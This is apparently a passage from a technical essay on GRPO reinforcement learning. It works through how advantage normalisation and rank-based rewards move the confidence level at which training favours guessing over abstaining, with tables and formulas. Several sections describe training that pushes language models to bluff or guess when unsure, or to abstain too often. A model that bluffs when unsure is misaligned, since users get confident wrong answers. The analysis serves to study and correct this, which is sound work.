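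For example, suppose 60% of a country's adults would answer "yes" to a survey question and 40% "no", and the trainer wants the model to answer in the same proportions. Each sampled answer's reward is twice the share of adults who would give it, minus the fraction of the other sampled answers in its group that match it. Suppose the model already says "yes" 60% of the time and the trainer samples two answers.

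| Answer | Own value | Effect on groupmate | Correct update (sum) | Mean-centring (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.04 | +0.16 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.04 | −0.24 |

The correct update gives both answers equal value and leaves the model unchanged. Mean-centring pushes the model towards "yes" until it never says "no". In a group of two, the penalty for repeating an answer falls equally on both copies and cancels when the trainer subtracts the average, which leaves only the popularity of each answer.

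Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. They told a nine-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and rewarded it as in the example. Its squared error against the real distribution of answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after 200 steps of GRPO with two samples per question. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's answers were the same. Adding division by the standard deviation made little difference (0.51). With four or eight samples per question, the error was 0.18, only slightly better than before training.

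Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's average reward, multiplied by the group size. This restores the answer's effect on its groupmates to its proper weight of +1. With two samples, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare, so they use an estimated baseline instead. The error fell to 0.08.

One objection is that a trainer may not care about the group's total reward, and might want to credit each answer only for its own reward, taking the others as given. Gao and colleagues reply that this would put zero weight on an answer's effect on its groupmates' rewards, whereas mean-centring puts a negative weight on it at every group size. No trainer would deliberately reward an answer for making the others score worse.

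The same mechanism reduced variety in open-ended writing, where the reward multiplied an answer's quality by how much it differed from the others in its group. With two samples, GRPO lowered the average number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.3 to 2.7. The quality of a single answer rose, so testing only one answer per prompt would have missed the loss of variety.

None of this is direct evidence about abstention. Gao and colleagues removed "Don't know" and "Refused" from the survey data before training, and the experiment measures whether a model reproduces a spread of opinion. Under the usual abstention reward, with its penalty λ, no answer affects another's reward, so by the identity, mean-centring should cause no distortion for Team-GRPO to correct. The warning applies when a trainer adds a term that makes one answer's reward depend on the others, such as a bonus for variety.

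The judge can also make a reward depend on the group. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score all the candidate translations of a sentence together, because judges that score one translation at a time often give several the same top mark. Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole group raised its accuracy at ranking translations from 56% to 70%. However, the scores have no fixed scale, so a translation's score can fall because a better one is present. A trainer who looked only at the advantage formula would miss this, but replacing one answer and scoring the group again would reveal it.

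### Rewards made from ranks

Some trainers deliberately make training a contest. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents to plan trips and write research reports, tasks with no answer key. They object to ordinary scoring because, as the agent improves, a judge scores nearly every attempt between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's inconsistency is then about as large as the real differences between attempts, and dividing by the scores' small standard deviation magnifies that inconsistency.

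ArenaRL has the judge compare attempts in pairs instead. Each attempt is first compared with a reference attempt that the model generates without random sampling. These results seed a knockout tournament so that strong attempts do not eliminate each other early. The best attempt gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. GRPO's usual formula then turns these rewards into advantages. For eight attempts, this method takes 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. Agents trained with the two methods did almost equally well, beating a fixed set of reference plans 32.5% and 32.9% of the time, respectively.

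With groups of 16, ArenaRL won 41.8% of comparisons on the travel tasks, against 16.4% for GRPO with ordinary scores. The two methods differed in more than ranking, because ArenaRL's judge also examined the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for the GRPO runs received only the final answer.

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) keep an ordinary reward model but use only the order of its scores. The best answer in the group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. They argue that the order of the scores is more trustworthy than the gaps because developers train reward models on which of two answers people prefer. On summarisation and chat, GOPO's answers beat GRPO's in most comparisons between models at the same training step, with a win rate of about 0.6 at best. GOPO also reached GRPO's highest validation reward in roughly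 half the steps.

Part of that speed may come from larger updates. In a group of eight, the average squared advantage under GOPO is 1.7 times that under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues report that their models also move away from the starting model faster. They suggest that ranking improves calibration too, but their evidence is a few sample texts, not a measurement of confidence against accuracy.

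A contest also makes training harder to monitor. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use repeated tournaments to train a model that writes research reports. They warn that the reward curve cannot show whether training has converged, because each reward only compares an answer with others from the same model. They therefore relied on a separate benchmark. Their best tournament design scored 55.1 on it, compared with 50.7 for the best alternative, but four of the ten designs they tried scored below that alternative.

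Team-GRPO cannot fix a reward made from ranks. The ranks in a group of eight always add up to the same total, so no answer can raise the group's reward, and the corrected update is zero on average. If the trainer wants the size of a success or failure to affect the update, the reward has to depend on it.

### One gamble under three formulas

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. A cautious answer always scores 6. A bold answer scores 7 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 4.2. The bold answer beats the cautious one 60% of the time but scores 1.8 points lower on average.

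With mean-centring in a group of two, the bold answer's expected advantage is 0.9 lower than the cautious one's, so training makes bold answers rarer. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, a bold answer paired with a cautious one gets +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, an average of +0.2, so training makes bold answers more common. Pairs of two bold or two cautious answers don't change the balance between bold and cautious on average. With the division, training therefore continues until every answer is bold, and the average score falls from 6 to 4.2.

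The next table extends the calculation to larger groups and gives the share of bold answers at which training settles. It assumes that the model starts with both bold and non-bold answers, that bold answers succeed or fail independently, and that no other term in the objective affects the result. The last column applies to GOPO and ArenaRL, with ties broken at random.

| Group size | Mean-centring | With standard-deviation division | Evenly spaced ranks |
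|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 8% | 100% |

With the division, training favours bold answers while they are rare. A rare bold answer is usually the only one in its group, so what matters is whether it scores above or below the others, not by how much. As bold answers become more common, most groups contain several, the size of their losses begins to matter, and training stops favouring them. At a group size of eight, the average score settles at about 5.7.

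Ranks offer no such protection, because an answer's rank depends only on how many others it beats. A bold answer has a 60% chance of beating each cautious one, however many there are. A larger group makes the ranking more precise, but the ranking still omits the size of the loss. The case for ranks is therefore strongest when the sizes of the scores are mostly noise, and much weaker when the trainer chose those sizes on purpose, as with a penalty for wrong answers.

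### How sampled answers differ from contestants

Unlike a worker in a tournament, a sampled answer has no rival, doesn't want a prize and doesn't decide how much risk to take. If bold answers win more often, training makes them more likely, whether or not the model represents anything like a competition. We therefore can't infer from a model's bluffing that it was trying to win.

The answers also come from a single model. Winning and losing answers both change its parameters, and the updated model then produces every answer in the next group, whereas competing workers can each try something different next time. Gao and colleagues describe this kind of training as a game a model plays against copies of itself. They note that the update resembles replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary biology in which a type becomes more common when it does better than the population's average.

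Economic theory can still be useful because a population can reach the equilibrium of a game by selection, without anyone working it out. In a simple test with four possible answers, Gao and colleagues calculated the equilibrium in advance for 12 training runs. All 12 ended close to it, with the differences in the four probabilities adding up to at most 0.018.

Other results about contests do not carry over. People who are behind may take a long shot, but a model cannot be behind while writing an answer, because the answer has no standing until it is complete. In a two-sample tournament, training weakens a gamble that beats a safe answer only one time in five, because it loses the other four. When a model is deciding whether to answer, the gambles that training strengthens are guesses that are more likely right than wrong but not reliable enough to justify the penalty.

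Feedback about rivals changed how people behaved in the card experiment by Brookins and colleagues, but it has no counterpart in model training. Telling a model that it is not competing would not change its advantages, so the remedy has to be in the reward or the formula that computes the advantages. A worker can also stop gambling once the tournament is over, whereas a trained model still answers users with the parameters it learned in the contest, even though each user sees only one answer and there is no group to beat.

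## Calculating the confidence at which training rewards a guess

A trainer sets the intended threshold by choosing the penalty λ. The learned threshold is the success rate above which the updates make answering more likely, and it can differ from the intended one. It depends on the penalty, the group size, the advantage formula and how often the model already answers, so a trainer can calculate it before training starts.

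The learned threshold can be well below the intended one. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82, but standard GRPO with groups of eight produces a learned threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.71. Training therefore encourages a guess that is right three times in four, even though such a guess loses points on average under this reward.

As a first step, the calculation treats each question separately and holds its success rate q fixed. In real training, many questions update the same parameters, so the effects of easy and hard questions combine.

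### The push towards answering

Let a be the answer rate, the probability that the model answers the question instead of abstaining. Training changes a by changing its log-odds, log(a/(1 − a)). A small rise in the log-odds raises the log-probability of answering at the rate 1 − a and lowers that of abstaining at the rate a. The update weights each sampled reply by its advantage, so the group's total push towards answering is

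(1 − a) × (summed advantage of the answers) − a × (summed advantage of the abstentions).

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the answers' sum is minus the abstentions' sum. Substituting this makes a cancel:

push towards answering = −(summed advantage of the abstentions).

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) proves an equivalent result for any choice between two kinds of reply. The result holds with or without dividing by the standard deviation.

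Every abstention earns 0, so its advantage is −m with mean-centring alone and −m/s when the centred reward is also divided by the standard deviation, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If the group contains j abstentions, the push towards answering is therefore j × m or j × m/s. A group that contains both answers and abstentions pushes the model towards answering if its average reward is positive, and towards abstaining if it is negative.

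The division therefore changes the size of each group's push but never its direction. It enlarges the push from a group with similar rewards and shrinks the push from a group with widely spread ones. The learned threshold is the value of q at which these pushes balance over all the groups the model might sample, so changing their sizes can move the threshold.

### Mean-centring keeps the intended threshold

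Under mean-centring, the average push has a simple formula. Consider one abstention in a group of G. Each of the other G − 1 replies is an answer with probability a, and an answer earns (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The abstention's expected advantage is therefore

−((G − 1)/G) × a × [(1 + λ)q − λ].

A group contains G(1 − a) abstentions on average, so the expected push towards answering is

(G − 1) × a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ].

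The factors before the square bracket are positive unless the model always answers or always abstains. The bracket is positive exactly when q is above λ/(1 + λ). The learned threshold therefore equals the intended one for every group size and answer rate. The same is true of RLOO, which differs only by a constant factor.

Training runs broadly agree with the calculation. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with mean-centring in seven conditions, covering logic problems, code and school arithmetic. In each, the model chose between a reply with a guaranteed reward and an attempt that earned a reward only if it succeeded. When attempts earned more on average at the start, no model had given them up by the end of training. In six conditions, they found one reward level at which every run settled on the guaranteed reply and another at which every run kept attempting. The predicted threshold lay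 between the two in four of the six, although the interval was sometimes wide. In the other two, models kept attempting slightly below the threshold. In the logic runs at least, this was because attempts became more successful during training, whereas the calculation assumes that q is fixed.

### With two replies, the penalty disappears

In a group of two, only a pair with one answer and one abstention affects the answer rate. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a right answer +1 and the abstention beside it −1. If the answer is wrong, the signs are reversed. Such a pair comes up with probability 2a(1 − a), so the expected push towards answering is

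2a(1 − a) × (2q − 1).

This formula does not contain λ, so the learned threshold is one half whether the penalty for a wrong answer is a tenth of a point or a hundred points. For example, with λ = 4.5 and q = 0.6, answering loses 1.2 points on average, but it scores higher than abstaining in 60% of mixed pairs, so training makes answering more common.

The penalty does have to be positive. At λ = 0, a wrong answer earns the same reward as an abstention, so the pair produces no update, while a right answer still earns more. Training then encourages answering at any q above zero, as the reward itself does.

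### A lone answer among abstentions

The penalty can also have no effect in larger groups, if the model abstains so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer. A lone answer gets an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. In a group of eight with λ = 4.5, a lone wrong answer lowers the average reward 4.5 times as far as a lone right answer raises it. But it also makes the standard deviation 4.5 times as large (1.49 instead of 0.33), so the advantage is 2.65 in size either way.

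Averaged over right and wrong answers, the lone answer's advantage is √(G − 1) × (2q − 1), which is positive above q = 1/2. Che and colleagues call this an effective penalty of 1, because setting the penalty to 1 would give the same threshold. At λ = 4.5, training pushes the model to answer questions with success rates between 0.50 and 0.82, even though abstaining on them earns a higher average reward. At q = 0.75, for instance, an answer loses 0.375 points on average, but the lone answer in a group of eight has an average advantage of +1.32.

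The proof of this result applies in the limit where answers are very rare. Che and colleagues also enumerated all possible groups and found that the push per answer matched the formula to three decimal places for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9.

They also tested it in training, but only on a four-parameter component that decided whether to answer. They trained this component on answers they had graded in advance and kept the 1.5-billion-parameter language model frozen. With groups of 64 and 256, the push was the same whether the penalty was 1, 4 or 9, as long as the answer rate was well below one answer per group. Their experiments on whole models used RLOO, which omits the division, so those runs do not test the effective penalty.

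### Several answers in a large group

Answers can be uncommon without the effective penalty being 1. If a model answers 5% of the time and the group size is 256, a group contains about 13 answers. The average reward and the standard deviation are then fairly similar from group to group, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales nearly all groups by about the same factor. Che and colleagues find that in this range the push has the same sign as the expected reward of answering, and the learned threshold is again close to λ/(1 + λ).

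The division still weakens the effect of a harsher penalty. In the enumeration for this case, with q = 0.3, raising the penalty λ from 1 to 50 roughly doubled the push against answering. Under mean-centring, the same change multiplies it by 87. A trainer who raises λ because the model is learning to abstain too slowly may therefore see little change.

On questions where the model's confidence is between one half and the intended threshold, whether training encourages answering now depends on how often the model already answers. Training makes answering rarer when a group usually contains several answers, but more common once most groups contain at most one. If the question's answer rate can move independently of other questions, it settles at roughly a constant divided by the group size, G. The constant depends on q, but how often the model guesses on these questions then depends more on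 the group size than on the penalty.

### A lone abstention among answers

By contrast, a model that has not yet learned to abstain answers almost every time, so a group with any abstention usually has just one. In a group of eight with λ = 4.5, the number of right answers among the other seven replies, from zero to seven, determines the abstention's advantage. The last column of the next table gives the probability of each number when q = 0.7.

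| Right answers out of seven | Average reward m | Standard deviation s | Advantage of the abstention | Probability at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.88 | 0.33 | −2.65 | 8.2% |
| 6 | +0.19 | 1.80 | −0.10 | 24.7% |
| 5 | −0.50 | 2.33 | +0.21 | 31.8% |
| 4 | −1.19 | 2.59 | +0.46 | 22.7% |
| 3 | −1.88 | 2.64 | +0.71 | 9.7% |
| 2 | −2.56 | 2.52 | +1.02 | 2.5% |
| 1 | −3.25 | 2.18 | +1.49 | 0.4% |
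| 0 | −3.94 | 1.49 | +2.65 | 0.02% |

Multiplying each advantage by its probability and adding the results gives +0.03, so at q = 0.7 training barely favours the abstention. This is because of the groups in the top row, where all seven answers are right. Their rewards are close together, so dividing by the standard deviation triples every advantage. A single wrong answer raises the standard deviation to 1.80, and the division then nearly halves every advantage. The groups with no errors favour answering most clearly, and although they are rare at q = 0.7, the formula gives them more than five times the weight of groups with one error.

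The next table gives the results of the same calculation at other success rates. Training strengthens abstaining where the number is positive and answering where it is negative.

| Success rate q | Expected advantage of the abstention, mean-centring | With standard-deviation division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.53 | +0.60 |
| 0.6 | +1.05 | +0.35 |
| 0.7 | +0.57 | +0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.09 | −0.46 |
| 0.9 | −0.39 | −1.27 |

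With mean-centring alone, training starts to favour guessing over abstaining at a confidence of 0.82, as intended. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, lowers that threshold to 0.71. On a question with q = 0.8, mean-centring alone slightly favours abstaining, while standard GRPO discourages it fairly strongly.

These numbers come from exact enumeration, not from training a model. The calculation leaves out the limits that trainers place on update size and the tiny constant that many programs add to s to avoid dividing by zero.

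### Between the two extremes

The learned threshold depends on how many replies in the group are answers. With λ = 4.5 and groups of eight, it is 0.50 with one answer, 0.61 with two, 0.66 with three, 0.69 with four, and 0.70 or 0.71 with five, six or seven. A model samples some mixture of these groups at any answer rate, so its learned threshold must lie between 0.50 and 0.71.

When q is above 0.71, training therefore favours answering at every answer rate, even though the reward favours abstaining up to 0.82. When q is below 0.50, training always favours abstaining. Between 0.50 and 0.71, the answer rate settles at an intermediate value, again assuming that it can move independently and that q stays fixed. This value is about 21% at q = 0.6 and about 72% at q = 0.7. Mean-centring would drive both rates towards zero.

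Anyone can repeat this calculation for another setting. For a group with k right answers, w wrong answers and j abstentions, let

S = k − λw and Q = k + λ²w.

The push towards answering with the division is then

j × S / √(G × Q − S²),

and it is zero for a unanimous group. Weighting this by the probability of each combination of replies and adding gives the average push at a chosen q and a. The learned threshold is the q at which the total is zero. The enumeration by Che and colleagues uses the same counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

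Larger groups reduce the error at one end but not at the other, as the learned thresholds for λ = 4.5 show.

| Group size | One answer, all others abstain | One abstention, all others answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When almost every reply is an answer, the share of errors in a larger group tends to be closer to the average, so the threshold approaches 0.82. The threshold for a lone answer stays at 0.50 no matter how many other replies abstain. Doubling the group size only makes lone answers less common at a given answer rate.

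Raising the penalty is not a dependable substitute either. When the formula divides by the standard deviation and one of the eight responses in a group abstains, the learned threshold approaches about 0.78 as λ grows without limit. No penalty can therefore raise the threshold in such a group to 0.9, where the model would abstain unless it was 90% likely to be right.

### Why the threshold moves towards one half

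In a group of two, or a larger group with only one answer, the division cancels the effect of the penalty's size. The result depends only on whether the answer scored better or worse than abstaining, so training favours answering if the answer is right more often than wrong. In mixed groups, the division cancels only part of the effect, and the confidence threshold moves only part of the way towards one half.

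The model therefore learns to guess too much if the trainer wanted a threshold above one half, and to abstain too much if the trainer wanted a threshold below one half.

The two mistakes are symmetric. Multiplying every reward by −1/λ turns a right answer into a loss of 1/λ and a wrong one into a gain of 1, and it reverses every advantage. A learned threshold of 0.71 at a penalty of 4.5 therefore implies a learned threshold of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 at a penalty of 2/9, for the same group size and number of abstentions. The intended threshold at 2/9 is 0.18. On a question with q = 0.25, answering earns about 0.08 points on average, but training still discourages it when each group of eight has one abstention. When only one response in each group answers, the learned threshold is 0.50 at this penalty too.

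If the penalty for a wrong answer is exactly 1, the learned threshold is one half, as intended, for every group size and answer rate. At q = 1/2, every possible group is as likely as the same group with right and wrong answers swapped. Because right and wrong answers are equally far in reward from an abstention, the two groups have opposite effects on the model's tendency to answer, and these cancel.

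Che and colleagues point out that two abstention training methods, TruthRL and TIAR, both use a penalty of 1. Their developers report fewer hallucinations without excessive refusal, but these results do not show that GRPO would train a model to follow the confidence threshold implied by a penalty of 3 or 9.

### When the certain reply is the bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the effect of restoring the division in a setting where abstention is not the safe reply. In their logic problems, a model sees some facts and rules and must say whether a goal follows from them. Answering "derivable" earns at least a fixed reward b, even without a valid proof. Answering "underivable" earns r if the model supplies supporting work that passes a check, and nothing otherwise. When the goal does not follow, the model can therefore bluff with "derivable" for a guaranteed reward or honestly attempt "underivable"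 and risk getting nothing.

Subtracting b from each payoff and dividing by r − b gives 0 for the bluff, 1 for a successful attempt and −b/(r − b) for a failed one. These are the payoffs of the abstention problem, with the bluff replacing "I don't know" and an intended threshold of b/r.

Their starting model succeeded in 77% of its attempts. They sampled 16 replies to each of 1,000 problems, estimated a success rate for each problem, and enumerated the groups of eight that these rates would produce. Under mean-centring, the push changed direction close to the correct point, at b/r between 0.77 and 0.80, depending on how often the model bluffed on each problem. With the division, it changed direction only at r = b. Training would thus favour attempts whenever a success earned a higher reward than a bluff, even though nearly a quarter of attempts failed.

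The cause is the same as in the top row of the table for λ = 4.5. When r is only slightly larger than b, a group in which every attempt succeeds has almost equal rewards, and dividing by their small standard deviation pushes the model strongly towards attempting. For this model, such groups outweighed the rest. The result also fits the single-question calculation, in which a huge penalty raises the learned threshold to only about 0.78, near this model's average success rate. Differences between problems add to the push towards attempting, because they make all-successful groups more common than the average success rate alone would suggest.

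In this case, the shift helps honesty. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the model more willing to take the uncertain option, which here is an honest attempt rather than a bluff. When the alternative is "I don't know", the uncertain option is a guess. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train a model with the division, and they call the prediction untested.

### Training with several thresholds

Attempts to teach one model many thresholds at once provide direct evidence from training. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a target t in the prompt and set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which makes t the intended threshold. Wu and others had earlier tried this with GRPO, but their model's error rate barely changed with the target. They attributed this to noise from training on many targets together, and another group suggested that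 a single model might lack the capacity.

He and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions. With the division, its abstention rates on held-out questions were nearly the same for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. When they removed the division and kept the rest of their method, the three rates differed. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 then increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. At 0.9, average accuracy was still below the level requested in the prompt. But the same model could respond to different targets without the division, which counts against the explanation based on capacity.

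They explain the failure with a short proof about groups that contain only two different rewards. If a fraction f of the group earns the higher reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives those replies an advantage of √((1 − f)/f) and the others −√(f/(1 − f)), whatever the rewards are. A group of wrong answers and abstentions therefore produces the same update at a target of 0.1 as at 0.9. The size of the penalty can affect the update only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare in training and became rarer.

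This result is more extreme than the enumeration for a lone abstention, where penalties of 2/9 and 4.5 still gave thresholds of 0.29 and 0.71. But at q = 0.7, 92% of groups of seven answers contain both right and wrong ones, and real training questions are often much more one-sided. From recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong without abstentions. If this were true of the answers in every group, the learned threshold would be one half at every positive penalty.

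Without the division, the large penalties at high targets sometimes made training unstable, and the abstention rate fluctuated sharply. Multiplying all the rewards for a target t by 1 − t keeps the penalties below 1 without moving the threshold, but it cuts the updates at a target of 0.9 to a tenth of their size. With this scaling throughout training, the abstention rates for the three targets nearly overlapped again. He and colleagues therefore started without the scaling and introduced it gradually.

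Raising the learning rate cannot fix this in a single run with many targets, because the rate applies to all of them. The learned threshold shows which way training pushes the model on a question, but a push in the right direction can be too weak to change what the model does.

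## Allowing for the difficulty of questions

A training set mixes easy and hard questions, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes how much each question counts in training. Very large groups can bring the learned threshold for a single question close to the intended one, but the division can still bias the model towards guessing or abstaining across the whole training set.

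### A lucky guess in a group of eight

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every other reply, including "I don't know", earns 0. If k of the G replies are right, the formula for groups with only two different rewards gives each right answer an advantage of +√((G − k)/k) and every other reply an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)).

On a hard question where only one of eight replies is right, that reply gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. On an easy question where seven are right, each of the seven gets +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. An abstention therefore loses seven times as much when the other seven replies are right as when only one is.

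Now suppose the lone right answer was a guess, and the other replies were five wrong guesses and two abstentions. The six guesses gain 2.65 − 5 × 0.38 = 0.76 between them, and the two abstentions lose the same amount. Training makes guessing more common even though five of the six guesses failed, because this reward gives a wrong guess the same 0 as an abstention. If the sixth guess had failed too, all eight replies would have earned 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them.

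Without the division, mean-centring still gives the guesses a positive total, though a smaller one, of +0.25. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers reverses this. Under standard GRPO, each abstention then gets +0.71 and the six guesses lose 1.41 in total. The lucky guess still gets +2.12, so training reinforces that answer even though it discourages guessing overall.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that guessing distorts training even when the model cannot abstain. On a four-choice question, a model that works out the answer 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 32.5% of the time, and more than two thirds of its right answers are guesses. GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a reasoned answer in the same group. In their groups of 16, a lone right answer gets an advantage of +3.87, although random guessing alone would produce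 four right answers on average.

Wang and colleagues also looked for guessable answers in MATH, a training set of about 7,500 problems without answer choices. In 56% of the problems, the answer is a small or medium-sized whole number, a simple fraction or similarly short. A model that always gave the most common answer, "2", would be right 2.7% of the time. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems. Guessing at random among those ten could not be right more than 2.7% of the time, though Wang and colleagues give its accuracy as 20.6%. Their guess rates for each type of answer imply that a blind guess is right on about 1.5% of the whole set, so lucky guesses are mainly a concern for multiple-choice questions.

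Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same advantage, however few there are in the group, and divides a negative advantage of the same total size among the other replies. A lucky guess that is the only right answer in its group then counts no more than each of seven right answers to an easy question. But the rule could penalize abstention heavily. If a right answer always gets +1, an abstention gets −7 when the other seven replies in its group are right.

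With a model of half a billion parameters, SignBalance averaged 36.6 on eight mathematics tests, against 34.2 for GRPO. The gains were largest on multiple-choice tests, such as a set of SAT questions where the score rose from 65.6 to 71.9. Every reported SAT score is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and that the gap was four of them. Dr. GRPO also gives rare right answers less extra weight than GRPO does, yet it averaged 34.2 as well, which counts somewhat against the explanation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the trained models' confidence.

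The update is also noisy when only one answer in a group is right. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that everything the model learns from success then comes from that one reply, so the reply's accidental features aren't averaged out. A confident tone could be one of those features.

### Extra weight for very easy and very hard questions

Mean-centring gives every question the same weight, since its average update follows the true gradient. In a very large group with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a question's update by about 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of a right answer.

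| Success rate q | Weight in very large groups | Weight in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 4.59 | 2.47 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.05 | 2.61 |

The weights are smaller in groups of eight because extreme questions often produce unanimous groups, which have no effect. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves that as a question becomes extremely easy or hard, the weight approaches √(G − 1), where G is the group size, instead of growing without limit. For a group of eight, that limit is 2.65.

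Evenly split groups still move the model furthest when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick prove that the update on a question is then that standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two average directions, one favouring right answers and the other favouring wrong ones. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. If the difference in directions is the same size for both groups, a group with one right answer in eight moves the model 66% as far as an evenly split group with the division, and 44% as far without it. From their recorded success rates on mathematics problems, they calculate that the division raises the share of the update from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

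Weighting the updates in this way amounts to changing what training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several training methods maximise the average, over all questions, of some increasing function of q. For REINFORCE, the function is q itself. For GRPO with very large groups, it is

2 arcsin √q,

whose slope is 1/√(q(1 − q)). Under this objective, raising a question's success rate from 0.50 to 0.60 is worth 0.20, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 is worth 0.48. REINFORCE values the two improvements equally.

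With only one question, the choice of function makes no difference to the best solution, since every increasing function of q is largest when q is 1. The same holds with many questions if the model is flexible enough to get them all right. Otherwise the model has to do worse on some questions to do better on others, and Davis and Recht say the effect of the function is then hard to guess. They see no reason to prefer any function to q itself.

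One argument for the extra weight is that, in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Another is that the arcsine objective still rewards accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated GRPO updates raise the success rate above the reference model's.

The weight creates a problem for anyone who adds another term to the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers the common penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Subtracting this penalty from the reward before the division changes both the group's average and its spread, and the penalty's effect varies from question to question. The paper therefore applies the penalty after computing the advantages. A bonus for abstaining has the same problem if it is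 added before the division.

### Why right answers to hard questions can get too little credit

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* finds that, in groups with both right and wrong answers, advantages are too low on hard questions, which seems to suggest the opposite. At q = 0.05 in groups of eight, a right answer's average mean-centred advantage is 0.83, but the accurate value is 1 − q, or 0.95. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the factor of 7/8 by which mean-centring differs from RLOO.

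The shortfall is larger with the division. A right answer at q = 0.05 would get +4.36 in a very large group. In a group of eight, no reply can get more than +2.65, and a right answer gets +2.35 on average, or 54% of the large-group value. Bay and Yearick find that reaching 95% of that value takes a group of 69 at q = 0.05, but only 11 at q = 0.5.

Both findings are correct because they use different standards of comparison. In groups of eight, the division gives a question with q = 0.05 a third more weight than one with q = 0.5, whereas mean-centring would weight them equally. In a very large group, the division would give the harder question more than twice the weight of the easier one.

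The practical advice does conflict. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* recommends strengthening the update on hard questions, with difficulty judged from a running record of the model's rewards. It reports higher scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Wang and colleagues want rare successes to count for less. The better choice depends on whether rare successes come from reasoning or from luck, and a reward based only on the final answer cannot distinguish the two. If wrong answers are not penalized, giving rare successes more weight also favors lucky guesses over abstentions in the same group.

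### Two questions the model cannot tell apart

The difficulty weights matter most for abstention when a model cannot tell which questions are hard. Suppose that the success rate is 0.95 on half the training questions and 0.4 on the other half, but the model cannot tell them apart and is equally likely to abstain on either kind. With a penalty of 3, the intended threshold is 0.75. The model's overall success rate is 0.675, so it should abstain on all of them.

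The trainer forms each group from replies to one question, so the standard deviation it divides by differs between kinds of question. An answer earns either 1 or −3. These rewards are four points apart, so their standard deviation is 4√(q(1 − q)).

| Success rate q | Average gain from answering | Standard deviation | Gain divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.80 | 0.87 | +0.92 |
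| 0.40 | −1.40 | 1.96 | −0.71 |
| Average of the two | −0.30 | | +0.10 |

Answering loses 0.30 points on average, so mean-centring alone favours abstaining. After the division, training favours answering. The division gives easy questions more weight because their rewards are consistent, even though more points are at stake on the harder ones.

The last column applies to very large groups in which nearly every reply is an answer. In groups of eight with one abstention, the error is larger. The abstention's expected advantage is −1.92 on an easy question and +0.72 on a harder one, an average of −0.60. With mean-centring, the average is +0.26. Under the reward itself, answering everything is worthwhile only if at least 64% of the questions are easy. With the division, training in these groups of eight favours answering once 27% are easy, when the model's overall success rate is only 0.55.

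A different mixture can produce the opposite error. Suppose that the model has a success rate of 0.9 on 85% of the questions and 0.05 on the other 15%. Answering them all earns 0.09 points on average. But the model gets the hard questions wrong almost every time, so their rewards vary little, and dividing by the standard deviation gives these questions more weight. In very large groups, the average after division is −0.06, and training favours abstaining. Whether standard GRPO trains a model to bluff or to abstain too often can therefore depend on which extreme questions the training set contains.

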